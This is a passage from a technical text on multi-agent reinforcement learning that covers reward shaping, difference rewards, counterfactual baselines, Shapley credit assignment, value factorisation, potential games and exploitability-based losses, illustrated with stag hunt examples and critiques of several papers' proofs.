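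A planning program can also supply the potential. In *Plan-based reward shaping for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Devlin and Kudenko (2016) placed two agents in a building with six flags. When both agents had reached the exit, each received 100 for every flag the pair had collected. The potential rose each time an agent completed a step of its plan. In one condition a planner divided the flags between the agents in advance, and in another each agent had its own plan to collect all six.

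In 30 repeats, the agents with coordinated plans consistently collected every flag and did best. Agents with conflicting plans did worse, though still better than unshaped agents. Typically one agent gave up its plan and walked straight to the exit, and the other collected all the flags by a longer route. Starting the Q-values at 600, the highest possible reward, made the agents explore more and narrowed the gap. But it slowed learning so much that with twelve flags Devlin and Kudenko could complete only one run. With a third agent starting in the middle of the building, agents with conflicting plans did about as well as they had with two, because they competed for fewer flags.

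Shaping normally changes only the speed of learning when there is one learner, but these experiments with several learners show gains in speed, final return or both, and sometimes a loss. The good potential in the coordination game improved both, shaping on the 50 m pitch with two takers improved only speed, and the football method learned more slowly but reached a better final result. The effect also depends on the learning algorithm. When Devlin had two agents walk to separate goals on a small grid, shaping made independent Q-learners faster without changing their final performance, but distributed Q-learning reached a good policy only with shaping.

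### Training in altered games first

Reward randomisation goes further than a potential can by temporarily changing the game. In Tang and colleagues' method, the designer draws several random versions of the reward, trains a separate group of agents on each, and scores every group under the original reward. The best group then continues training in the original game, a stage called fine-tuning.

In the stag hunt, suppose the four payoffs are random numbers between −1 and 1. In a quarter of draws, stag is better whatever the partner does, so training always ends at mutual stag. In another quarter, each hunter wants to match the other, and by symmetry half of these cases end at mutual stag. The chance per draw is 3/8, so at least one of ten draws leads to mutual stag about 99% of the time. Tang and colleagues give the chance for N draws as at least 1 − 0.6ᴺ, which is very close. These odds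 don't depend on how risky stag is in the original game, because new payoffs change the size of the basin that leads to mutual stag. Restarting with new policies leaves that basin as small as it was.

Fine-tuning then starts with both hunters almost always choosing stag. This is well inside stag's basin of attraction in the original game, so they keep choosing it. If the behaviour learned in the altered game is not an equilibrium of the original, fine-tuning can move the agents away from it. Fine-tuning uses only the original reward, so if training converges, the altered payoffs do not affect what counts as an equilibrium.

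Tang and colleagues also tried this in games that take many steps. In Monster-Hunt, two agents on a 5 × 5 grid each get 5 for catching a monster together, lose 2 for meeting it alone and get 2 for eating an apple. One useful change to the rewards made apples worthless and removed the penalty for meeting the monster alone. The agents learned to stand together on one square and wait for the monster. After fine-tuning, they learned a better strategy of meeting first and then chasing the monster together. Six baselines, including exploration bonuses and sharing the agents' rewards, reached lower payoffs.

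In a simplified version of the online game Agar.io, where players grow by eating smaller cells and can also eat each other, the gain was much larger when losing mass carried no penalty. Without the penalty, agents trained in parallel on the original reward scored 3.3, while the best group from the altered games scored 6.0 in the original game and 8.9 after fine-tuning. With the penalty, the parallel agents scored 3.8 and the fine-tuned agents 4.3, a small difference for an experiment with three random seeds.

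The method requires many training runs and a way to score their results. The designer also has to know which parts of the reward to vary. In Tang and colleagues' games this was easy, because the reward was a weighted sum of a few events, such as catching the monster or eating an apple. The agents have to train together in the altered games, so the designer must control all of them during that training.

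## How can a team reward be split without moving the team's goal?

When one designer trains a whole team, every agent often receives the same reward, such as the result of a match. The agents then share a goal, but each has trouble learning whether its own action helped, which is known as the credit assignment problem.

In the beach problem, a standard test, agents choose which section of a beach to visit. *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues, 2014) uses 100 agents and five sections. A section with x people on it is worth x·e^(−x/7), which is highest at 7 people, and the team reward is the sum over all sections. The best total, about 10.3, comes from putting 7 agents on each of four sections and crowding the other 72 onto the fifth. If one agent leaves the crowd for a section of 7, the total falls by about 0.02, which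 the moves of the 99 other exploring agents easily hide.

Rewarding each agent only with the value of its own section gives it a clear signal, but that signal encourages a move that hurts the team. The agent that leaves the crowd raises its own reward from almost 0 to 2.55 while lowering the team's reward.

### Difference rewards

The difference reward, which Wolpert and Tumer developed, pays an agent the team's reward minus what the team would have received had that agent taken a default action cᵢ:

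Dᵢ(a) = u(a) − u(cᵢ, a₋ᵢ).

The default can also be the agent's absence. On the beach, every section except the agent's own then cancels out of its reward. An agent in the crowded section of 72 gets −0.0003 and would get −0.024 if it joined a section of 7, so it stays.

Rădulescu, Vrancx and Nowé (2017), in *Analysing Congestion Problems in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, name two aims of difference rewards. The first is factoredness, which means that whatever raises the agent's reward also raises the team's. The second is learnability, which means that other agents have less influence on the agent's reward. With 100 agents and six sections of capacity 6, difference rewards beat both the team reward and the own-section reward over 50 trials. Another method, which groups sections and penalises agents on overcrowded sections, did as well only if one group contained a single section. Choosing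 that grouping requires knowing in advance that one section should be overcrowded.

In a one-shot game, the subtracted term u(cᵢ, a₋ᵢ) doesn't depend on agent i's own action. It is an opponent-dependent offset, so every best response and every Nash equilibrium stays the same. To see this in the stag hunt, suppose both hunters receive the sum of their payoffs. (Pooling the payoffs changes the game, so take the pooled reward as the team's goal.)

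| Pooled stag hunt | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 8 | 3 |
| Hare | 3 | 4 |

If the default action is hare, a hunter who hunts stag gets 5 when the other hunts stag and −1 when the other hunts hare, while hunting hare always gives 0. Mutual stag and mutual hare are still equilibria, and the mixed equilibrium still has each hunter choosing stag with probability 1/6. Making stag the default leaves these equilibria unchanged, but each hunter then gets 0 when both hunt stag and 1 when both hunt hare, even though the team does better with mutual stag. A designer should therefore judge training by the team reward, not by the agents' difference rewards.

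### Over several steps

When agents act more than once, the subtracted term is no longer an offset, because it depends on the state, which the agent's earlier actions helped create.

Suppose two hunters share a reward over two steps, without discounting. On the first step, hunter 1 either drives a stag towards its partner or looks for hares, and neither choice earns a reward yet. If hunter 1 drove the stag, its partner catches the stag on the second step and the team gets 10, whatever hunter 1 does then. If hunter 1 looked for hares, the team gets 3 when it catches one on the second step and 0 when it rests.

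The team should take the stag, but if the default is to rest, hunter 1's difference reward after driving the stag is 10 − 10 = 0, because the partner would have caught it anyway. After going for hares, the reward is 3 − 0 = 3. Hunter 1 therefore prefers hares, and the team's best plan is no longer an equilibrium.

Difference rewards can change a task's equilibria, as the example of the two hunters shows. Devlin and colleagues reached the same conclusion by arguing that only potential-based terms preserve the equilibria of every task. Their argument has a gap, because the theorem behind it covers added terms that are fixed before the task's rewards are chosen, whereas a difference reward depends on those rewards.

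Their paper combines difference rewards with potential-based shaping in two ways. The first, Counterfactual as Potential (CaP), keeps the team reward and uses the team's performance without agent i as agent i's shaping potential. Because this is potential-based shaping, the team game keeps its Nash equilibria, provided the code handles the end of each episode correctly and accounts for changes in the potential as the other agents move. The second, DRiP, replaces the team reward with the difference reward and adds shaping from a hand-written potential. It keeps the equilibria of the difference-reward game, which may not be the team's, and hunter 1 would still go for hares.

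DRiP nevertheless learned best in both test domains. Devlin and colleagues report that it converged up to 23.8 times faster than difference rewards alone in the beach problem with a single move per episode. They counted a method as converged once ten consecutive episodes fell within 5% of its average over the last 150. Their potential already contained most of the solution, because it gave each agent a bonus for going to the section assigned to it in the best arrangement. Another potential, which drew agents to slightly overcrowded sections, made the final result worse.

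CaP does not need a hand-written potential. With one move per episode, it did better than the plain team reward but worse than the team reward with the hand-written potential. With five moves, the potential helped much less, and CaP did better than both.

The other headline figure, joint policies up to 196% better than with difference rewards alone, comes from four agents exploring a 100 × 100 grid for 250 steps. They had to observe four points of interest near the corners, one worth five times as much as the others, and the team reward counted only the best observation of each point. DRiP's potential was the distance from the centre, where the agents started. Difference rewards were a weak baseline there, since agents rewarded only for the value of their own observations also outperformed them. On a 10 × 10 grid, difference rewards and these individual rewards had tied.

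### Baselines instead of rewards

A policy-gradient learner can use the same comparison without changing its reward. After taking action aᵢ in state s, it moves its policy in the direction ∇log πᵢ(aᵢ | s), multiplied by a score for how well things went. The designer may subtract a baseline b from the score. As *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, b can be anything that doesn't depend on the agent's action. Averaged over the agent's own choices, its contribution is

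b · Σ πᵢ(aᵢ | s) ∇log πᵢ(aᵢ | s) = b · ∇ Σ πᵢ(aᵢ | s) = b · ∇1 = 0.

The baseline makes updates less noisy but doesn't change their average direction. It affects only the update for the step where the learner subtracts it, whereas a changed reward also enters the returns of all earlier actions.

Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, built their method, COMA, on this. During training, a central network called the critic estimates the team's return Q(s, a) for each joint action. Agent i's score is

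Aᵢ(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σ πᵢ(bᵢ | s) Q(s, bᵢ, a₋ᵢ),

where the sum runs over the agent's possible actions bᵢ and the others' actions stay fixed. The agent's own average behaviour takes the place of a default action.

In the hunters' example, suppose hunter 1 makes each of its two choices half the time. Driving the stag is worth 10 to the team. Going for hares is worth 1.5, because the hunter catches one only half the time. The baseline is the average of the two, 5.75, so driving the stag scores +4.25 and going for hares scores −4.25, and the hunter learns to drive the stag. If the critic is inaccurate, the baseline still averages out of the gradient, but errors in the first term, Q(s, a), can push the policy the wrong way.

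Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on small StarCraft battles in which each unit saw only its surroundings. They trained each method 35 times. The table gives average win rates for COMA, the same method with the estimated value of the state as an ordinary baseline, and a hand-written rule.

| Battle | COMA | Ordinary baseline | Hand-written rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines a side | 87% | 83% | 35% |
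| 5 marines a side | 81% | 71% | 66% |
| 5 wraiths a side | 82% | 76% | 70% |
| 2 dragoons and 3 zealots a side | 47% | 39% | 63% |

The counterfactual baseline helped in every battle, by 4 to 10 points, though the hand-written rule won the last battle more often than either.

COMA's critic is hard to train because its targets depend on its own changing estimates. Dr.Reinforce, introduced in *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (Castellini, Devlin and colleagues, 2020), avoids this problem by comparing rewards instead of returns. Each step's difference reward is R(s, a) minus the average of R(s, bᵢ, a₋ᵢ) over actions bᵢ drawn from the agent's own policy. An action's score is the discounted sum of the difference rewards from that step on. If the reward function is unknown, a variant, Dr.ReinforceR, trains a network to predict it.

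Castellini and colleagues present a proof that the subtracted sum is an unbiased baseline, but they treat the whole sum as independent of the agent's current action. Only the first term is independent of it, because the later terms depend on later states, which the current action influences.

The difference reward is the reward minus its average over the agent's own policy, so in any later state it averages to zero. The later terms therefore vanish from the expected update, leaving only the immediate difference reward, as if future rewards didn't count. Hunter 1's first choice earns no immediate reward, so on average Dr.Reinforce doesn't push it toward driving the stag. Subtracting only the current step's average from the full team return would remove this bias.

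Dr.Reinforce still did well in experiments repeated ten times each, some with teams of eight or more agents. In one task, agents spread out to cover landmarks on a 10 × 10 grid, and in the other they kept a randomly moving prey in sight. In the landmark task, Dr.Reinforce learned good policies at every team size when given the true reward function, and Dr.ReinforceR beat COMA. In the prey task with five or eight predators, COMA did worse than independent learners. These tasks may suit a short-sighted method, because the landmark reward depends on distance, so a good move is rewarded immediately, and a predator next to its prey can follow it by looking one step ahead.

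### Credits that add up

Shapley values, from cooperative game theory, add up to the team reward, while difference rewards generally don't. If agents join the team one at a time, an agent's Shapley value is the amount it adds to the team reward when it joins, averaged over all possible joining orders.

In an example from Garrido-Merchán, agents 1 and 2 each produce 4 alone and agent 3 produces 1. Any two agents working together produce 3 more than they would separately, and all three together produce 5 more, for a total of 14.

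| | Adds if first | Adds if second | Adds if third | Shapley value | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 4 | 7 | 6 | 5.67 | 6 |
| Agent 2 | 4 | 7 | 6 | 5.67 | 6 |
| Agent 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2.67 | 3 |
| Total | | | | 14 | 15 |

The difference reward is what an agent adds if it joins last, so here each agent gets credit for the final bonus. Difference rewards can also give too little credit. If two agents can each do the same job alone, and the job is worth 10, each has a difference reward of 0 but a Shapley value of 5. Shapley values take more computation, because with n agents each one requires a comparison for each of the 2ⁿ⁻¹ possible groups of other agents. In practice, methods sample some of the orders in which agents could join.

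Shares that add up to the team reward can still lead an agent to lower that reward. Suppose a team gets 8 if both hunters hunt stag, 4 if both hunt hare, 6 if only hunter 2 hunts stag, and 0 if only hunter 1 does. Absent hunters count as hunting hare. When both hunt stag, hunter 1 adds 0 − 4 = −4 if it joins first and 8 − 6 = 2 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is the average, −1. It would get 0 for hunting hare, so it switches, and the team's reward falls from 8 to 6. With a difference reward, hunter 1 would get 8 − 6 = 2 for hunting stag and would keep doing so.

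If every agent received an equal share of the team reward, the shares would sum to the total and the equilibria would not change, but the credit assignment problem would remain.

### Spreading a delayed reward

Some teams receive their whole reward at the end of an episode, so a designer may want to divide it over time as well as between agents. Kapoor, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *Agent-Temporal Credit Assignment for Optimal Policy Preservation in Sparse Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, train a network to do both. If the team earns R in an episode, their method, TAR², pays agent i at step t

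rᵢₜ = w′ᵢₜ · wₜ · R,

where the weights wₜ add up to 1 over the steps and the weights w′ᵢₜ add up to 1 over the agents at each step.

The TAR² paper states that the method preserves optimal policies because these payments are potential-based shaping. In the proof, agent i's potential at step t is R times the sum of its weights up to that step. But R depends on how the episode ends, so this potential isn't a function of the state. More importantly, it isn't zero at the end of the episode. If the agent's weights over the episode add up to σ, the final potential is σR, and nothing cancels it, so the agent's total reward, including the original R, is (1 + σ)R.

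This is harmless if σ is the same in every episode, because it only rescales the reward. If σ varies, it can reverse the agent's preferences. Suppose one plan earns the team 10 and gives agent i a share of 20%, while another earns the team 9 and gives it 50%. The team reward plus the agent's share is 12 under the first plan and 13.5 under the second, so the agent prefers the plan that is worse for the team. It would also prefer that plan if it received only its share, which is 2 under the first plan and 4.5 under the second.

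The claim that TAR² keeps the direction of every policy-gradient update also fails, for the same reason. The proof shows that the agent follows the gradient of the average of σR instead of the average of R, with σ between 0 and 1. The two gradients have the same direction if σ is constant, but they point in opposite directions in the example.

*TAR²* (Kapoor, Tessera and colleagues, 2025) repeats both claims for a version with an improved network. In three football tasks and three StarCraft-like battles, agents trained with this version earned more reward than agents trained with four other redistribution methods. In the football tasks, they also matched or beat agents trained with frequent hand-designed rewards. So the method can work well in practice, but the proofs don't guarantee that the agents are still pursuing the team's goal.

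Splitting a reward over time, rather than among agents, is easier to do without changing the goal. *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026) trains a conversational agent whose reward arrives on the last turn. The agent also receives the change in a potential after each turn. The potential is zero at the start and end, so without discounting, the total for each conversation is exactly the original reward. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) divides the outcome over one agent's steps with Shapley values, and proves that the expected gradient and the optimal policy stay the same. With a discount factor below 1, rewards given earlier would have to be smaller to keep the same discounted total.

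*Implicit Credit Learning for Sparse-Reward Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes a more limited claim about splitting reward between agents. Its method learns local credits from final outcomes. The paper shows when these credits reproduce the gradient of the learned team reward, and bounds the error when they don't.

### Value factorisation

Another approach leaves the reward alone and splits the team's value function. Each agent i has its own function Qᵢ, and a mixing function f combines them into an estimate of the team's return:

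Q_tot(s, a) = f(Q₁(s, a₁), …, Qₙ(s, aₙ)).

Training fits Q_tot = f(Q₁, …, Qₙ) to the team reward, and each agent then picks the action with its highest Qᵢ. In value decomposition networks, f is a sum. In QMIX, f is a monotone mixing network, so it can be any function that never decreases when one of the Qᵢ rises. Both guarantee that the agents' separate choices together maximise Q_tot, so the agents can coordinate without communicating. But these limits on f may prevent Q_tot from matching the true returns.

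A monotone f requires each agent to rank its actions the same way whatever the others do. The prisoner's dilemma with pooled payoffs meets this condition. The team gets 6 if both cooperate, 5 if one does and 2 if neither does, so cooperating always raises the team's payoff. A monotone network can represent this game exactly, while any sum of per-agent values is wrong by at least 0.5 in at least one cell. The pooled stag hunt fails the condition because each agent's better choice is whichever animal the other is hunting.

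Garrido-Merchán's example has the same structure with larger numbers:

| Team reward | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | −12 |
| B | −12 | 0 |

If the first agent plays A, the second does better by 20 with A than with B. If the first plays B, the second does better by 12 with B than with A. A monotone network would need the second agent's Q-value for A to be both higher and lower than its Q-value for B, which is impossible. The best possible sum of the two agents' Q-values is off by 8 in every cell of the payoff table.

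A poor fit can still lead to a good choice. If each agent plays A with probability q while collecting data, a sum fitted by least squares gives A an advantage over B of 20q − 12(1 − q) = 32q − 12. If q is above 3/8, both agents choose A and earn 8. If it is below 3/8, they choose B and earn 0. An independent learner would switch at the same point, so in this game the factorisation doesn't help agents escape the worse equilibrium.

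The restriction to monotone functions is stricter than necessary. In this game, the agents could still reach the best outcome through separate choices if both had a higher Q-value for A. Later architectures such as QTRAN and QPLEX try to cover more of these games. More data cannot help a network learn a value function it cannot represent, so Garrido-Merchán recommends comparing the trained team with a planner that chooses all actions jointly.

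## When can a game be replaced by a single objective?

A team with a common reward already has a single objective. Agents with different rewards sometimes have one too, if some function increases whenever any one agent changes its strategy to improve its own payoff. Ordinary optimisation of this function finds an equilibrium. But even if the function preserves all of the game's equilibria, its maximum can be an equilibrium that is worse for every agent than another.

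### Game potentials

Monderer and Shapley (1996) defined an exact potential game as one with a function P of the joint action whose change always equals the change in an agent's own payoff when that agent alone switches from action bᵢ to action aᵢ:

uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ) = P(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − P(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ).

In a weighted potential game, agent i's payoff changes by wᵢ times the change in P, where wᵢ is that agent's positive weight. In an ordinal potential game, only the signs of the two changes have to agree.

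A common-payoff game is an exact potential game whose P is the shared reward. Difference rewards have the same P in a one-shot game, because they differ from the shared reward only by an offset. The stag hunt is also an exact potential game, although its hunters have separate payoffs. Its P is what both hunters receive in the offset stag hunt: 1 if both hunt stag, 2 if both hunt hare and 0 otherwise. When a hunter switches from hare to stag, P and the hunter's own payoff both rise by 1 if the partner hunts stag and both fall by 2 if the partner hunts hare.

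One test for an exact potential doesn't require guessing P. Starting from any joint action, one agent switches actions, then a second agent does, then each switches back in the same order. P is back at its starting value, so the gains of whoever moved at each step must sum to zero. Monderer and Shapley proved that a game has an exact potential if and only if this holds for every such four-step loop. Starting from mutual hare, the hunters' gains are −2, +1, −1 and +2, which sum to zero.

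Matching pennies fails. Two players each show heads or tails, and the first wins a point from the second if the coins match and loses one if they differ. Starting from two heads, the second player gains 2 by switching, the first gains 2 by following, and so on round the loop. The gains add up to 8, so no P exists. (For a weighted potential, each gain is divided by the mover's weight before adding.)

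At the joint action with the highest P, no agent can raise P by switching alone, so none can raise its own payoff, and the joint action is an equilibrium. Randomising doesn't help, because the expected value of P under a mixture is an average of its values at individual joint actions. If agents take turns switching to actions that raise their own payoffs, every switch raises P. A finite game has finitely many joint actions, so the switching must end, and it ends at an equilibrium in which no agent randomises.

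### What the potential leaves out

In the stag hunt, the potential P is highest when both hunters choose hare, so maximising it gives each hunter 2 instead of the 4 they would get if both chose stag. Independent learning does better on average, because gradient learners with random starting policies reach mutual stag in 2/9 of cases.

A hunter's payoff equals P plus 3 if its partner hunts stag, and P if its partner hunts hare. The 3 is what each hunter adds to the other's payoff by hunting stag. P leaves out this offset, so the same P also fits the offset stag hunt, where, unlike in the original game, mutual hare is the better outcome. Tewolde cites a result by Morris and Ui that the weighted potential games are exactly the games that a positive affine transformation can turn into common-payoff games. Replacing a game by its potential therefore preserves the mixed equilibria too, but like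 any such transformation it can lose information, such as which outcome is better for the players.

The prisoner's dilemma has a potential of 0 at mutual cooperation, 2 when one player defects, and 3 at mutual defection. The players' total payoff in those outcomes is 6, 5 and 2, so the potential rises as the total payoff falls.

The maximum of P isn't always a bad outcome. Garrido-Merchán gives an example with two pure equilibria, one with payoffs of 5 and 4 and the other with payoffs of 4 each, and P is higher at the first. In a two-player, two-action potential game with two strict equilibria, P is highest at the risk-dominant one (unless the two tie). A designer can check in advance whether that is also the equilibrium with the higher payoffs.

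### Potentials for Markov games

In a Markov game, agents choose policies, so the potential has to be a function of policies. A Markov potential game has a function P_s(π) for each state s such that, whenever agent i alone changes its policy from πᵢ to πᵢ′,

Vᵢ(s; πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(s; πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) = P_s(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − P_s(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ).

Here Vᵢ is agent i's expected return from state s. Potential-based shaping does not affect whether a game qualifies, because it shifts an agent's return from s by the same amount under every joint policy.

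*Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (Leonardos, Overman and colleagues, 2021) proved that independent learners converge in these games. All agents simultaneously follow the gradients of their own returns, without knowing the others' objectives. By the definition above, the gradient of agent i's return with respect to its own policy is also the gradient of P, so the agents' steps add up to a single step of gradient ascent on P. Since P is smooth, ascent with a small enough step size reaches a point where P is nearly flat. When the other agents' policies are fixed, agent i faces an ordinary Markov decision process, where a nearly flat point is nearly optimal. So every agent is close to a best response.

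With exact gradients, training reaches an ε-Nash equilibrium at some point within a number of steps proportional to 1/ε². In such an equilibrium, no agent can gain more than ε by deviating. The bound on the number of steps grows only linearly with the number of agents, although the number of joint actions grows exponentially. It also contains a factor of 1/(1 − γ)⁵, which is 100,000 times larger at γ = 0.99 than at γ = 0.9, so it is a poor guide to how long training takes in practice.

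When agents estimate gradients from experience, the bound on training is proportional to 1/ε⁶, where ε is the permitted error, so halving ε multiplies the bound by 64. *Convex Markov Games and Beyond* (Barakat, Panageas and Varvitsiotis, 2026) reduces this to order 1/ε⁵ for ordinary play and 1/ε⁴ with a simulator that the learner can query freely, so halving ε multiplies the bound by 32 or 16. The result also covers agents whose goal isn't a sum of rewards, such as those that try to visit states as evenly as possible. These guarantees don't ensure that the final policy is close to an equilibrium. *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (2026) lists a result in which the last policy converges to an equilibrium under independent natural policy gradient, a variant that rescales each step.

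None of these results determines which equilibrium the agents reach. In the one-shot stag hunt, P(x, y) = xy + 2(1 − x)(1 − y), where x and y are the hunters' probabilities of choosing stag. P has a peak at each pure equilibrium, and gradient ascent climbs one peak from 2/9 of the starting points and the other from 7/9. The mixed equilibrium is a saddle point of P. From there, P rises if both hunters move a little towards stag or both move a little towards hare, but neither can raise it alone.

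### A potential game in every state

Leonardos and colleagues show that a game can be a potential game in every state without being a Markov potential game, so a designer can't just check each state separately. In their first example, agent A receives 2 in state 0 and agent B receives 2 in state 1, whatever they do. Each agent chooses 0 or 1, and the state flips if their choices differ. No action affects the immediate reward, so each state on its own is trivially a potential game. But actions do affect the next state. In state 0, A does better if the choices match and B does better if they differ, as in matching pennies. If both agents use fixed choices, one of them can always do better by switching. Every Markov potential game has an equilibrium in which no agent randomises, so this game isn't one.

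A game can lack an exact potential even when the agents largely agree. In a second example, the agents stay in the first state while both choose action 0, and otherwise move to a second state forever. If they choose action 0 with probabilities p and q, each agent's return from the first state is a shared term plus an offset that depends only on the other agent's policy, all divided by 1 − γpq. In a one-shot game, such an offset wouldn't rule out an exact potential, but here each agent's own policy also affects how many times it collects the offset, so no exact potential exists. An ordinal potential does exist, and Leonardos and colleagues show that policy gradient still converges in this case, though they don't give a rate.

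Conversely, a Markov potential game can contain a state that is purely competitive on its own. For example, two agents might play a zero-sum game in one state, and on the next step each receives the reward the other just earned, scaled up to offset discounting. Both agents then get the same total discounted reward over the two steps, so the pair of states fits into a Markov potential game.

These examples conflict with a recommendation by Garrido-Merchán, who describes checking for a Markov potential as the most valuable structural check before choosing an algorithm and gives two sufficient conditions that cover most cases. One is a common reward, which is correct. The other is a reward of the form

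Rᵢ(s, a) = R_shared(s, a) + gᵢ(s, aᵢ),

where the second term depends only on the state and the agent's own action. In a one-shot game this suffices, with P equal to the shared reward plus everyone's own terms. In a Markov game it doesn't. The first example of Leonardos and colleagues has this form, with a shared reward of 0, g_A equal to 2 in state 0, and g_B equal to 2 in state 1. The agents' actions change the state, and through it what the other agent's own term pays. A's gain is B's loss there, so the sum of the terms never changes, while each agent's return does.

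The condition needs a restriction on transitions. Leonardos and colleagues prove that a potential game in every state is enough if the agents' actions don't affect the next state. In *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games*, Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026) assume instead that each agent changes only its own part of the state, as robots with separate positions do. A potential at every step is then enough if it also accounts for changes in the agent's own part of the state. The shared-plus-own form then works if each agent's own term depends only on its own part of the state. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) pairs separable rewards with next states that don't depend on the current state. That isn't enough unless "separable" also means that the agents value states alike. If A and B have opposite preferences over states 0 and 1, and the next state is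 0 when their actions match and 1 when they differ, they are again playing matching pennies.

Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Markov α-Potential Games*, point out that few realistic games have been proved to be Markov potential games. They relax the definition so that when one agent changes its policy, the change in the potential may differ from the change in that agent's value by up to α. Every finite Markov game satisfies this for some α, and under the joint policy that maximises the potential, no agent can gain more than α by changing its policy alone. If each agent's reward is a shared reward plus a private term, α is at most proportional to the size of the private terms, so maximising the potential gives a near-equilibrium when those terms are small.

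For other games the result can be trivial. In matching pennies, the gains around a loop of four deviations sum to 8, so any P must be wrong by at least 2 on one of them, which makes α at least 2. No player can gain more than 2 by deviating, so every joint policy is an equilibrium up to α.

### Exploitability as a loss

Exploitability turns any game into a minimisation problem, whether or not the game has a potential, because it is zero at the equilibria and positive everywhere else. For a joint policy π it is

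E(π) = Σᵢ [max over πᵢ′ of uᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(π)].

Researchers also call exploitability NashConv or the Nikaido-Isoda function. If both hunters choose stag half the time, each gets (4 + 0 + 3 + 2)/4 = 2.25 on average. A hunter who switched to the best response, always choosing hare, would get 2.5. Each hunter could therefore gain 0.25, and the exploitability is the sum of these gains, 0.5. The table gives the exploitability when both hunters choose stag with the same probability.

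| Probability of stag | 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 5/6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitability | 0 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.17 | 0 |

In the stag hunt, total exploitability is not convex, because it has three minima separated by two bumps. Gradient descent on it therefore ends at different points depending on where it starts, and these can differ from the points that independent learners reach. When both hunters choose stag with probability 1/2, a hunter following its own payoff shifts towards hare. Descending the total exploitability moves both hunters towards stag, because that reduces what each would gain by switching to hare. They stop at the mixed equilibrium, where each chooses stag with probability 2/3, which independent learners almost never reach. This equilibrium pays more than mutual hare and less than mutual stag. Total exploitability is 0 at all three equilibria, so minimizing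 it does not favour mutual stag.

In large games, an algorithm has to estimate the loss from sampled play. With four players and 66 actions each, for example, the payoff table has about 76 million entries. The maximum in the formula biases these estimates. Suppose the hunters play the mixed equilibrium, and the algorithm samples one of the partner's actions and takes the best reply to it. The reply earns 4 in two thirds of samples and 2 in the rest, or 10/3 on average. The hunter's actual payoff is 8/3, so the estimated gain averages 2/3 for each hunter, although the true gain is zero.

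*Approximating Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games via Stochastic Optimization* (Gemp, Marris and Piliouras, 2023) uses a loss that doesn't require a maximum over actions. When an agent plays every action with some probability, it is best-responding exactly when all its actions have the same expected payoff. The loss therefore sums the squared differences between each action's expected payoff and the average over the agent's actions. Squaring a noisy estimate also introduces bias, but multiplying two independent estimates avoids it. At the mixed equilibrium, one sample of the partner's action gives stag an advantage of +1 with probability 2/3 and −2 with probability 1/3. The square of this advantage averages 2, while the product of two independent samples averages 0, the correct value.

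This loss misses equilibria in which agents don't randomise. At mutual stag the two actions earn 4 and 3, so the loss is positive although nobody wants to switch. It also misses the only equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma. Gemp and colleagues therefore add an entropy bonus with weight τ, which rewards agents for randomising. The loss is then zero exactly at the logit quantal response equilibria with λ = 1/τ. With payoffs between 0 and 1, no player can gain more than τ times the natural logarithm of the number of joint actions by switching strategy at zero loss. For two players with two actions each and τ = 0.1, that limit is 0.14.

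They compared stochastic gradient descent on their loss, without the bonus, with earlier methods on four games. It beat them in some games, but in Blotto, where players divide troops between battlefields, saddle points slowed it, and its final exploitability was low but not zero. In small samples from several standard games, they found few local minima at high exploitability, which is encouraging. *Tree-Based Stochastic Optimization for Solving Large-Scale Urban Network Security Games* (2025) reports that estimates of this loss are very noisy, and describes a later loss by Meng and colleagues that needs only one random sample for an unbiased estimate and so has lower variance.

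Marrinan, Shanbhag and Yousefian (2025), in *On the Sampling-based Computation of Nash Equilibria under Uncertainty*, use sampling to minimise the Nikaido-Isoda function in games with continuous choices. Their method doesn't require the game to have a potential, but it does require a condition that many games don't satisfy, which guarantees that any point where the descent stalls is an equilibrium.

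### Why general games stay hard

A game with finitely many players and actions always has an equilibrium, but finding one can be hard. Gemp and colleagues cite the result of Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou that even approximating one is PPAD-complete, so a fast general method would give a fast way to solve every problem in that class. Writing the equilibria as the zeros of a loss can't remove this difficulty. If we could quickly turn every game into a loss that gradient descent always minimised quickly, we would have such a method.

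Gemp and colleagues prove that a search that gradually refines a grid over joint strategies will reach a global minimum. The proof requires the equilibria of the game with the entropy bonus to be isolated from each other, and the number of samples needed grows steeply with the size of the game. According to their bound, ignoring logarithmic factors, halving the optimisation error takes 2⁸ = 256 times as many samples with two players and two actions each, and 2²⁶⁸ times as many with four players and 66 actions each.

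Gemp and colleagues suggest that a designer could also add a term to the loss that favours equilibria with a high total payoff. But deciding whether a game has an equilibrium whose total payoff exceeds a given number is NP-hard, and so is approximating the highest total payoff of any equilibrium. These are worst-case results, and they point out that training a neural network is also hard in the worst case, though it often works in practice. Their evidence that finding equilibria will work as well is limited to a handful of games.

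### Games equivalent to zero-sum games

Two-player zero-sum games are the main exception. In a two-player game, total exploitability is

max over x′ of u₁(x′, y) + max over y′ of u₂(x, y′) − [u₁(x, y) + u₂(x, y)].

The first two terms are maxima of linear functions, so they are convex. Any nonconvexity comes from the bracket, which contributes a multiple of xy in the stag hunt. In a zero-sum game the bracket is zero, so the loss is convex and linear programming finds its minimum efficiently, even though independent learners may cycle.

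A positive affine transformation can reveal that a game belongs to this class without looking like it, an idea that goes back to Moulin and Vial (1978). Take the prisoner's dilemma and lower the payoff of a lone cooperator from 0 to −1. Defecting now gains exactly 2 whatever the other player does. Subtract 3 from a player's payoff when the other cooperates and 1 when the other defects:

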